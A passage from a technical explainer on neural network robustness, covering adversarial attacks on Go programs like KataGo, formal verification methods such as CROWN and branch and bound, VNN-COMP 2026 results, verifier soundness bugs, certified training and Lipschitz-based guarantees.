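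KataGo's developer responded with adversarial training. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, about 0.1% of KataGo's training games since December 2022 have started from positions with the ring attack under way. The original adversary stopped winning. But in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries against the improved networks and tested two further defences.

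In one, they spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training a new adversary against the improved KataGo. In the other, they trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a different network design, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional layers, which process the board in small patches.

| Network | New adversary's win rate | KataGo's or the new program's visits |
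|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 91%, with a new kind of attack | 512 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds, final adversary of the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

All but the first of these adversaries used some version of the ring attack. The first got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit and then exploited a rule against repeating positions. Training this first adversary took 6% of the computation used to train KataGo.

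The defences did help. The separately trained adversary in the fifth row won only 4% of games when KataGo had 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's account of the work, reports that the 65% in the second row fell to 27% at 65,536 visits. Each trained version of KataGo also learned to beat the particular adversaries it had met, but not the general idea that a ring can be captured. Changing the ring's size or the stones inside it, which hardly matters to a person, was enough to make KataGo vulnerable again.

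A different network design did not remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from training the network on games against itself, which may rarely produce such rings. They did not test this. They propose training against a much wider variety of attacks, but in the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the tests don't show whether a current version would still lose. An adversary's win rate is also only a lower limit on how often a network can be beaten, because a better adversary might win more often.

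The same pattern appeared outside games in *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which tested a decoder, a network that identifies errors in quantum computers. An attacking network succeeded 91.2% of the time. After the decoder's adversarial training, the attacker's success rate fell to 16.2%, and successful attacks on the main weak spot fell by 96%. A new attacking network then found a different weak spot. The training also lowered the decoder's accuracy on ordinary data from about 96% to 94.5%.

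Training an adversary is slow, and the adversary may keep finding the same failure. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, an alternative that works without gradients and without training a second network. It uses a quality-diversity search, which keeps a varied set of harmful situations instead of only the worst one. This makes it useful for surveying a game-playing program's weaknesses before training an adversary to exploit one of them.

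### Choosing and checking the second network

The right method depends on which kind of failure matters. A generator like AdvGAN is suited to making small changes to very many inputs, and a latent search is suited to finding realistic new inputs. A learned perturbation set is suited to testing one physical change for which paired examples exist. Testing a program that interacts with others requires an adversarial player.

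1. **Check what the generator can produce.** Take real inputs that it did not see in training and search for the closest match it can make. List the conditions that it reproduces badly or not at all, and test those with real data.
2. **Measure the generator's own mistakes.** Have people label a random sample of its ordinary outputs before any attack. If 5% don't show the intended class, a target that is always right will seem to fail on about 5% of them.
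3. **Search from many starting points and count different failures.** Two hundred near-copies of one image are a single finding, and may be a sign of mode collapse.
4. **Have people label every reported failure, or a random sample.** They should not see the intended label or the target's answer, and they should be able to say that an image shows nothing recognisable. Mixing in real images with known labels reveals how often the labellers themselves are wrong.
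5. **Compare with simpler methods.** Give PGD, or random sampling from the same generator, the same amount of computation. If either finds more confirmed failures, the second network is poorly trained or unnecessary.
6. **After any repair, train a new second network.** Start one from the old network, to look for variations of the known failure, and another from scratch, to look for new ones. Tseng and colleagues found the attack that gives away two stones by starting from an early version of the adversary that had not yet learned the ring attack.
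7. **State what each percentage is a share of.** Report separately how many searches found an error, how many of those errors people confirmed, and how much computation the search took. For a proof, state the generator and the range of its latent variables.
8. **Reproduce important failures outside the generator.** If a generated image suggests that a classifier misses cyclists at dusk, photograph cyclists at dusk.

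## Proving that no failure exists within stated bounds

A verifier can prove that no counterexample exists because it analyzes the whole perturbation set at once. Attacks and generators test one input at a time, so they can find counterexamples but cannot rule them out. In the example network at (1, 0.5) with ε = 0.40, the perturbation set contains infinitely many points, yet a few lines of arithmetic prove that the margin is positive at all of them.

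### What a verifier receives and returns

A verifier receives a network, a specification and a time limit. The specification describes the set C of allowed inputs and the condition that the output must meet. For a classifier, the question is usually whether

m(x) > 0 for every x in C,

where C contains every input within ε of one test image. There are three possible answers:

- **Proved:** no counterexample exists in C.
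- **Counterexample:** the verifier returns an input in C at which the margin is not positive.
- **Unknown:** the verifier ran out of time or memory, or its method was too coarse to decide.

A verifier is sound if it never reports "proved" when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given unlimited time, it always returns a definite answer. Many tools print "sat" when they find a counterexample and "unsat" when they prove that none exists, because they search for an input that satisfies the definition of a counterexample.

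Most verifiers first run a quick attack such as PGD, because finding a failure rules out a proof. If the attack fails, they compute a lower bound on the margin. A positive bound proves that no failure exists in the region being checked, but a negative bound is inconclusive because the true minimum margin may still be positive.

### Interval bounds

The simplest method computes a lower and upper bound on each unit's value, one layer at a time. With ε = 0.40, x1 lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and x2 between 0.1 and 0.9. The sum x1 + x2 then lies between 0.7 and 2.3, and the difference x1 − x2 between −0.3 and 1.3. The ReLU leaves the first range unchanged and raises the lower end of the second to 0. The margin is therefore at least 0.7 − 1.3 = −0.6. Because this bound is negative, it neither rules out a failure nor shows that one exists.

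The bound is low because it combines values that cannot occur together. The sum reaches 0.7 only when x1 is 0.6, and the difference reaches 1.3 only when x1 is 1.4. Interval arithmetic does not account for both units receiving the same x1. In a deep network, this looseness accumulates from layer to layer.

### Linear relaxation

CROWN, a widely used method, keeps track of these shared inputs by replacing each ReLU with straight lines that enclose it:

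1. Find a range from l to u for the sum z that enters each ReLU.
2. If the range contains no negative values, replace the ReLU with z. If it contains no positive values, replace the ReLU with 0. Such units are called stable, and replacing them loses nothing.
3. If the range includes both signs, the unit is unstable. Enclose it between an upper line, u(z − l)/(u − l), and a lower line, αz, with α between 0 and 1.
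4. Work back from the margin to the inputs. Use the upper line for a unit that lowers the margin and the lower line for one that raises it.
5. The result is a linear function of the inputs. Find its minimum by setting each input to whichever end of its range makes the function smaller.

In the example with ε = 0.40, the unit for the correct label is stable and equals x1 + x2. The rival's unit is unstable, with l = −0.3 and u = 1.3, so its upper line is 0.8125(x1 − x2) + 0.24375. Subtracting this from x1 + x2 gives

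m ≥ 0.1875·x1 + 1.8125·x2 − 0.24375.

Both coefficients are positive, so the lower bound is smallest at x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.1, where it equals 0.05. This proves that the network is correct on the whole perturbation set. The network's true minimum is 0.2.

The lower line does not matter here, because the only unstable unit lowers the margin. In larger networks, the choice of α affects the bound, so α-CROWN uses gradients to find good values.

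Some verifiers use zonotopes instead. A zonotope describes a set by its centre and a list of directions in which points can vary. Because each direction can affect many units, a zonotope also preserves the link between units that share an input, and in the example it gives the same bound of 0.05. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that, in practice, verifiers limit the number of directions to save time. All these methods are forms of abstract interpretation, a technique first developed to analyse ordinary programs. Singh et al. (2025) review how researchers have adapted it to neural networks.

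### Branch and bound

With ε = 0.45, interval bounds give −0.8 and the linear relaxation gives −0.1, so neither proves the specification. But the only loss in the relaxation comes from not knowing the sign of x1 − x2. The verifier can treat the two signs as separate cases:

- If x1 − x2 is positive or zero, the margin is exactly 2·x2, which is at least 2 × 0.05 = 0.1.
- If x1 − x2 is negative, the rival's unit is 0 and the margin is x1 + x2, which is at least 0.6.

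One of these cases must apply, so the margin is always at least 0.1. The table compares the methods.

| Method | Lower bound at ε = 0.40 | Lower bound at ε = 0.45 | Range of ε it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −0.6 | −0.8 | below 0.25 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.05 | −0.1 | below about 0.417 |
| Linear relaxation with one split | 0.2 | 0.1 | below 0.5 |

No method could prove more, because the network's true limit is 0.5.

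Larger networks need many splits. Branch and bound organises them as follows:

1. Start a list with one problem, in which no signs are fixed.
2. Take a problem from the list and compute a lower bound on the margin.
3. If the bound is positive, this problem is finished.
4. If not, look for a counterexample, and stop if there is one.
5. Otherwise, choose an unstable unit and add two new problems to the list, one for each sign of its input.
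6. If the list becomes empty, the specification is proved. If time runs out first, the answer is "unknown".

*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* works through a network with four hidden units, which have 16 possible combinations of signs. The verifier examines only four cases because it finishes some branches early. For example, fixing one unit as inactive settles eight combinations at once. A network with k unstable units can have up to 2^k cases, so a verifier needs good bounds to finish most branches early.

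A verifier can also split the range of an input. If it cuts the range of x2 at 0.5, it can also prove the example for ε = 0.45. Splitting inputs suits networks that have few of them, such as ACAS Xu, a set of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs each. It is infeasible for an image if the verifier has to split most of the pixels, since halving the range of each of 784 pixels gives 2^784 boxes.

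An "unknown" answer may say more about how someone wrote the network than about how it behaves. The ReluSplitter benchmark in the annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, takes a network and builds another that computes the same outputs but is harder to verify. It does this by replacing stable units with unstable ones. In the example network with ε = 0.40, the stable unit max(0, z), where z = x1 + x2, always equals

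1.5 + max(0, z − 1.5) − max(0, 1.5 − z).

The margin is the same at every allowed point, but both new units are unstable, and the best bound from the linear relaxation falls from 0.05 to −0.2. The verifier now needs to split cases to prove what it could previously prove in one step.

### Solvers: Reluplex and mixed-integer programming

Other verifiers translate the network into a set of constraints and pass them to a general solver. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and at first allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It then corrects these violations one at a time and splits a ReLU into two cases only if repeated corrections fail. The verifier Marabou builds on this work.

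Mixed-integer programming gives each unstable unit a switch, a, that must be 0 or 1. If z is the unit's input and r its output, the constraints are

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u·a, r ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

When a = 0, the constraints force r to be 0 and z to be 0 or less. When a = 1, they force r to equal z and z to be 0 or more. These are exactly the two cases of a ReLU. A solver then minimises the margin subject to the constraints. In the example with ε = 0.45, it finds a minimum of 0.1.

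If the solver can set the switch to any value between 0 and 1, the highest possible r is exactly CROWN's upper line, and the minimum is again −0.1. A general solver can produce tight bounds but scales poorly to large networks, while CROWN's calculations run quickly on graphics processors. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming for some smaller networks and its own branch and bound for the rest.

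### Why verification is hard

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is an NP-complete problem. It is in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, because checking a proposed counterexample takes one run of the network. It is complete because a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

The proof translates a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Each variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1, where 1 means true.

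- For each clause, add the unit max(0, 1 − s), where s is the number of true terms in the clause. The unit gives 0 if the clause is satisfied and 1 if not. Let y1 be 1 minus the sum of these units.
- For each variable, add the units max(0, x) and max(0, 2x − 1). Their difference is 0 if x is 0 or 1 and positive anywhere in between. Let y2 be the sum of these differences.

A network built from a 3-SAT formula has an input that gives y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0 exactly when the formula has a solution. For a formula with v variables and c clauses, the network needs only c + 2v hidden units, so a verifier that was fast on every network could solve 3-SAT quickly. VNN-COMP includes a benchmark of 100 networks with this number of hidden units, half of them built from formulas that have a solution. Because the right answers are known, the benchmark also tests whether verifiers are correct.

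NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many practical ones are much easier. But it does mean that no verifier can answer every question in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size) unless P = NP. Verifiers for large networks therefore usually give up completeness and keep soundness, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes.

Researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the time needed for 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, to say more precisely how long the hardest cases must take. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an AI-generated proof that a computer program has checked, as Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Lower bounds on verification time that rest on the hypothesis have therefore lost their support. The NP-completeness result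 still stands because it does not depend on the hypothesis, and whether P equals NP remains open. The refutation does not by itself make verification practical for large networks. For example, a running time of 2^√n would contradict the hypothesis but still require 2^100 steps when n = 10,000.

### Results of VNN-COMP 2026

The VNN-COMP competition compares verifiers using standard file formats and rented machines of equal cost. Ladner and colleagues report that the regular track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks, 467 networks and 3,373 instances, where an instance is one network with one specification and a time limit. An extended track added six benchmarks with 245 instances.

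A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, got none for answering "unknown", and lost 150 for an incorrect answer. The organisers rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark got 100, for a maximum total of 2,400 in the regular track. The table shows the top four tools and a simple baseline.

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect answers or missing counterexamples |
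|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple (baseline) | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 instances, or 94%. It had also won in 2025, when NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

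Vibecheck, a new verifier, came within three percent of the winner's score. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It combines most of the methods described above, including zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound. Its result shows that an AI agent can write a verifier that outperforms tools research groups have developed for years. But a verifier is useful only if people can trust its proofs, so independent checks become more important as AI agents write more verifiers.

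SuperSimple runs PGD and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting the problem into cases. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. An assessor who only wants to find failures can therefore use simple tools to find most of the failures the winner would find, but proofs usually require branch and bound.

The 94% success rate is probably higher than other users would get on their own networks. Nearly a third of the instances come from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters. The largest network, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters but accounts for only 18 instances, some of which change a single pixel. Some other perturbations are also tiny, such as camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre in MetaRoom, a benchmark on indoor robots. Teams can also tune their tools to particular benchmarks, and the winning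 team proposed or helped to propose at least seven of the 24 regular ones.

### Certified training

Verification works much better on networks trained to make it easy. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst input that an attack finds, which may be lower than the true worst-case loss. Certified training instead minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. In the example network with ε = 0.40, the true minimum margin of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.60, while the interval bound of −0.6 gives a loss of 1.04. Training on the interval-bound loss pushes the network towards weights that make the interval bound tighter.

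Training on interval bounds alone can greatly reduce accuracy, because the bounds are so pessimistic. MTL-IBP, a more recent method, uses a weighted average of the two losses. With equal weights, the loss in the example would be 0.82.

Kaulen trained six image networks with MTL-IBP for a VNN-COMP benchmark and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no allowed change causes an error. The last column adds the images that timed out, any of which may also be robust.

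| Test set and ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
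| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

At 2/255, the standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wide one may be more robust. Their ranges overlap, so only more computation could settle which is better. Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 timed out, using about 35 days of running time without producing an answer. An assessment should therefore report timeouts separately from counterexamples.

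Networks with certified robustness are currently much less accurate than the best networks without it. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation bound of 8/255, the top network on RobustBench classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack. The certified network classifies 57.19% of clean images correctly and is certified on 35.49%. Resolving the verifier's timeouts could add at most 1.34 points to the certified figure, so part of the gap is a real difference in robustness. A better attack could still lower the RobustBench score, but not the certified figure if the verifier is correct.

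Each of these proofs covers just the inputs near one image, so a certified accuracy of 66.04% only estimates how often a proof would succeed on new images of the same kind.

### Errors in the verifier

A mathematical method may be sound while the program that implements it is not. Such errors are hard to notice because, when a verifier reports a proof and nobody can find a counterexample, the proof may be correct or the counterexample may be hard to find. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision-transformer benchmark, and the organisers later found that a problem with an external solver had made these results unsound.

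Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, tested verifiers on networks with counterexamples that they had planted and hidden themselves:

1. They generated random inputs with random labels, and chose a secret counterexample near the edge of the perturbation set for half of them.
2. They trained each network to misclassify the secret points by only a small margin, since a large error would be easier to find.
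3. At the same time, they used adversarial training to remove other counterexamples. They reused perturbations from up to 300 earlier rounds, because training on new ones alone tended to undo what the network had learned.
4. They attacked the finished networks with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps, and kept only the counterexamples that neither attack found.

Attacks far more thorough than usual failed to find 206 of the 260 counterexamples planted in 26 networks. In two networks examined more closely, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from inputs the network classified correctly, so the region of error around each was tiny.

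Three verifiers returned "proved" for specifications with a planted counterexample. The 2023 version of Marabou did so 29 times, on two vision transformers and one other network. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each did so 10 times when splitting on units, always on networks with average pooling. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs on the networks they supported.

The verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both used a library that handled average pooling incorrectly. Average pooling replaces each block of neighbouring values with their average. The library's code was written for blocks that don't overlap, so when they did, it computed bounds for a different network from the one being checked. The library's developers have since fixed the fault. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code, and an assessor who wants a second opinion should choose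 a tool with a different codebase.

The planted networks were small, with at most 75 inputs, and a verifier that passes the test may still have other bugs. For a real assessment, it makes sense to build a similar test from the same layer types as the network under review.

A "proved" answer may also come from a tool that does not attempt a proof. SobolBox, which took part in VNN-COMP 2026, samples many inputs, searches for extreme outputs and reports "unsat" if none of them violates the specification. Its developer calls these answers high-confidence but unsound, yet the tool earned points for 204 of them. Some other verifiers also offer methods with only probabilistic guarantees, so it helps to know how a tool works before treating its answers as guarantees.

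### Rounding errors

Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In single precision, a common format for neural networks, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the computer cannot store 100,000,001 and rounds it down. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. So two programs running the same network can get slightly different outputs if they add numbers in a different order. When the margin is close to zero, they may assign different labels.

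Under earlier VNN-COMP rules, a counterexample could exceed the specification's limits by a small tolerance, to allow for rounding errors. Contradictory answers could therefore both count as correct. In the example network with ε = 0.4999, x2 is at least 0.0001, so the margin is at least 0.0002 and the specification holds. But if a rule allowed inputs to exceed the limit by 0.001, a tool could return x2 = −0.0009, where the margin is −0.0018, and have it accepted as a counterexample.

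In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to meet the original limits exactly, and they ran it through the network on a fixed version of standard software. The counterexample counted fully only if the output also violated the specification exactly. If the output came within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool still got its points, but its answer could not be used to penalise another tool that had reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, because the standard software also rounds.

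Proofs can account for rounding, and PyRAT's developers say that it does so when running on an ordinary processor. Another approach is to verify the code that runs the network instead of an idealised description of it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 test programs with known answers for tools that do this, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks. A simpler precaution is to require the margin to stay larger than any plausible rounding error.

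### Proofs of the wrong specification

Even a correct proof does not establish the intended guarantee if the specification is wrong. Scaling is a common source of error. Suppose a program divides pixel values by 0.25 before they enter the network. A limit ε of 8/255, or about 0.031, on changes to the original pixels then becomes about 0.125 for the network's inputs. If someone enters 0.031 as the limit on those inputs, the proof covers changes only a quarter as large as intended.

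The set of allowed inputs can also be empty by mistake, for example if someone swaps a lower and an upper limit. A sound verifier will then correctly report that the set contains no counterexample. To catch such errors, an assessor can check that the set includes the original test input, then run the verifier on a case that should fail. In the example network, ε = 0.6 should produce a counterexample such as (1, −0.1). If the verifier reports a proof instead, the specification or the tool has an error.

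Output conditions can also be too weak. VNN-COMP's benchmark for YOLO, a network that finds objects in images, requires at least one box to identify the right object with enough confidence. A network could meet this requirement and still detect objects that are not there.

The networks in the safeNLP benchmark classify sentences, for example to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. To build each perturbation set, the benchmark's creators generated rewordings of a sentence, used a language model to convert each one into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing those lists. A proof covers every point in the box, including many that may not correspond to any sentence. Other rewordings with the same meaning may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

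### Proofs that another program can check

A counterexample is easy to check, but accepting a "proved" answer normally means trusting the whole verifier. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes an alternative in which the verifier also writes out its proof and a much simpler program checks it, so only the checker has to be correct.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced proof production for the verifier Marabou. Writing the proofs increased its running time by an average of 5.7% on the ACAS Xu benchmark, and checking them was usually much faster than the original verification. But proofs for neural networks can be very large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reduced their size by an average of 37% to 82%, depending on the benchmark, and their checking time by 30% to 88%.

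*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* describes a proof format that works with different branch-and-bound verifiers. A proof lists the final cases and the signs that define each one. The checker first confirms that the cases cover every combination of signs, then uses a solver to confirm that no case contains a counterexample. For the example network with ε = 0.45, the proof has two cases, one for each sign of x1 − x2.

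This checker has about 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT. On 400 problems with 16 networks, NeuralSAT and the checker together finished 363 within 1,000 seconds each, while Marabou and its own checker finished 70. The test used only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, because the checker did not support other types.

Proof checking would probably catch an error like the one with average pooling if the checker supported such layers and handled the overlapping blocks correctly. It still relies on the solver, which also rounds numbers, and it cannot show whether the specification is right. VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs, but its organisers have made requiring them a long-term goal.

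### How far verification reaches towards transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to bound than ReLU networks. Their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and simple bounds on such products can be very loose. For example, if x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, interval arithmetic puts x(1 − x) between 0.16 and 0.36, though the true range is 0.24 to 0.25.

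VNN-COMP's vision transformer benchmark shows the scale at which verifiers now work. Its two networks have about 70,000 parameters each and classify only 60% and 62% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their designers reduced the number of layers and replaced one type of layer with one that is easier to verify. Each pixel may change by at most 1/255.

Verification can also need more memory than one graphics processor has. A linear relaxation that expresses 100,000 units in terms of the 150,528 input values of an ImageNet picture may need 15 billion coefficients, or about 60 gigabytes. Most VNN-COMP tools used graphics processors with 24 gigabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, adapted two methods for training large models so that several processors can share this work.

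Researchers have begun to try verification on language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested a method for proving that small changes to the internal numbers of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, would not change its predicted next word or word fragment. The method succeeded on 20 of 50 samples with changes of up to 0.002. But it relied on a safety multiplier, which the researchers set to 2.0 because that value eliminated the false guarantees they had observed. This is good evidence that the remaining guarantees are correct, but not proof. NeuralSAT's developers have also proposed ZonoGPT, a variant of zonotopes intended for large GPT models.

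Even a valid proof of this kind would not show that a model handles rewording. Language models convert each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, and replacing a token usually changes those numbers by much more than 0.002. Covering every possible text is not feasible either, because GPT-2's 50,257 tokens can form about 10^47 ten-token sequences. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model would, in the worst case, have to try them all.

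Verification is more realistic if the specification allows only a limited list of changes. With three possible synonyms for each of ten words, a sentence has 4^10, or about a million, versions. A tester can run a small model on all of them, and if every answer is right, the model is proven to meet this specification. With thirty such words there are about 10^18 versions, so the tester again needs a method that can reason about many of them at once.

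## Guarantees from slope limits and from random noise

If a network's margin is 1 and no change to the input can lower it by more than 2 per unit of distance, every change smaller than 0.5 leaves the answer correct. This method takes far less computation than exact verification, and designers have applied it to networks with more than a billion parameters. It is hard to find a limit on the slope that is both valid and low enough to be useful.

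### The safe radius

The Lipschitz constant of the margin is the smallest number L for which

|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for all inputs x and x′, where ‖x − x′‖ is the size of the change in the chosen norm. A change of size r lowers the margin by at most L·r, so the answer stays correct as long as r is less than m(x)/L. This quotient is the safe radius. With several rival labels, the tester computes it for each rival and takes the smallest. Overestimating L gives a radius that is valid but too small, while underestimating it can give a false guarantee.

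The constant L is the largest size of the margin's gradient. For L2 changes, that size is the gradient's ordinary length. For L-infinity changes, it is the sum of the absolute values, because every input can move by the full amount at once. In the example network, the gradient is (0, 2) where both units are active, (1, 1) where only the correct label's unit is active, and (−1, 1) where only the rival's is. The absolute values add up to 2 in all three cases, so L is 2 for L-infinity changes. At (1, 0.5), the safe radius is 1/2 = 0.5, which is also the network's true limit.

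### Multiplying the layers' norms

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network is NP-hard. The easiest upper bound to compute is the product of the layers' norms, where a layer's norm is the largest factor by which it can enlarge a change in its input. A ReLU never enlarges a change, so it doesn't increase the product.

In the example network, changing each input by up to 1 changes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 by up to 2 each, so the first layer has norm 2. The second layer subtracts one unit from the other and also has norm 2. The product of the norms is 4, which gives a radius of 0.25, half the true value. The product is too high because reaching it would require both units to change by 2 in opposite directions at the same time. Raising x1 + x2 by 2 means raising both inputs by 1, which leaves x1 − x2 unchanged.

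The gap between the product of the layers' norms and the network's true constant tends to grow with depth because each layer can add to it. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two positive numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has norm 2, but the second undoes the first. With ten layers alternating this way, the product is 1,024 and the true constant is 1. Real layers rarely cancel exactly, but the bound loosens whenever one layer's most sensitive direction does not align with the next one's.

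LipSDP, a method from 2019, bounds the slope of the whole network at once by solving an optimisation problem over matrices. It uses the fact that a ReLU's slope always lies between 0 and 1. Researchers found counterexamples to one variant, so *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses a more restricted form that avoids them. The computation LipSDP needs also rises steeply with depth. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, split the problem into small ones solved layer by layer, so the computation grows only in proportion to depth. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, derived formulas that need no solver and give tighter bounds than an earlier fast method of this kind.

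Xu and Sivaranjani also limit the calculation to a region around one input, where some ReLUs may be always on or always off. At (−1, 2) in the example network, the margin is 1 and the rival's unit stays off for every L2 change below 2.12. The gradient there is (1, 1), with length 1.41, so the safe radius is 0.71, compared with 0.5 from the global L2 constant of 2. The certified radius can't extend beyond the region, so a very small region gives a tight constant but certifies only a very small radius.

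For small enough regions, Xu and Sivaranjani's bounds came close to the length of the gradient at the region's centre, and no valid bound can be lower than that. Another method, LipMIP, is exact for ReLU networks on bounded regions, but the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes it as needing considerably more computation.

### Networks with a built-in slope limit

For L2 changes, multiplying the layer norms in the example network gives an exact bound. Each layer has norm √2, and the product, 2, is the length of the gradient (0, 2). The bound is exact because the first layer stretches every direction equally, so some input change produces the worst case for the second layer.

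Designers build some networks from layers that are orthogonal matrices, such as rotations, which leave all lengths unchanged. Such a network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, however deep it is. If the list of scores has constant 1, the difference between any two scores has a constant of at most √2, so a margin of 1 certifies a radius of about 0.71. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, computing the certificate then takes only one run of the network.

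Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training used to take a lot of computation, and most of these networks had at most 32 million parameters. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained networks with one to two billion parameters. It updated each matrix by small rotations, approximated with a few matrix multiplications, and corrected the accumulated error after each pass through the data. It also replaced convolutions with simple shifts of the image, after proving that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with the sign reversed. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1 improved by up to 8% over earlier networks of this type.

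Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls quickly as the radius grows. BRONet-L, a network from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), classifies 81.6% of clean images correctly. Its certified accuracy is 70.6% at an L2 radius of 36/255, 57.2% at 72/255 and 42.5% at 108/255. A radius of 108/255 allows one pixel value to change by 108 brightness levels out of 255, or 100 values to change by about 11 levels each.

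### CLEVER: estimating the slope from samples

Most networks have no built-in slope limit. For these, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed the CLEVER score, which estimates the local constant by sampling. The steps for one image and one wrong label are:

1. Choose a region around the image. In the experiments, its radius was 5.
2. Draw 1,024 random points in the region, compute the size of the margin's gradient at each, and keep the largest.
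3. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima, and take its upper end as the estimate of L.
5. Divide the margin by the estimate. If the result exceeds the region's radius, use that radius instead.

Step 4 relies on extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in random samples. If the distribution of the suitably scaled maximum converges as samples grow, its limit must belong to one of three families of curves. The reverse Weibull family has a finite upper limit, and so do the slopes of a network with a Lipschitz constant. If the 500 maxima cluster just below 2, for instance, the fitted curve may end at 2 even though no sample reached it.

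If an attack finds a counterexample at a smaller distance from the image than the score, the score is too high. With randomly chosen wrong labels and L2 changes, this happened for 2% of images on the ImageNet networks MobileNet and ResNet-50, but for 23% on Inception-v3, also an ImageNet network. Weng and colleagues note that the differences on Inception-v3 were fairly small, but the score still can't be treated as a guarantee.

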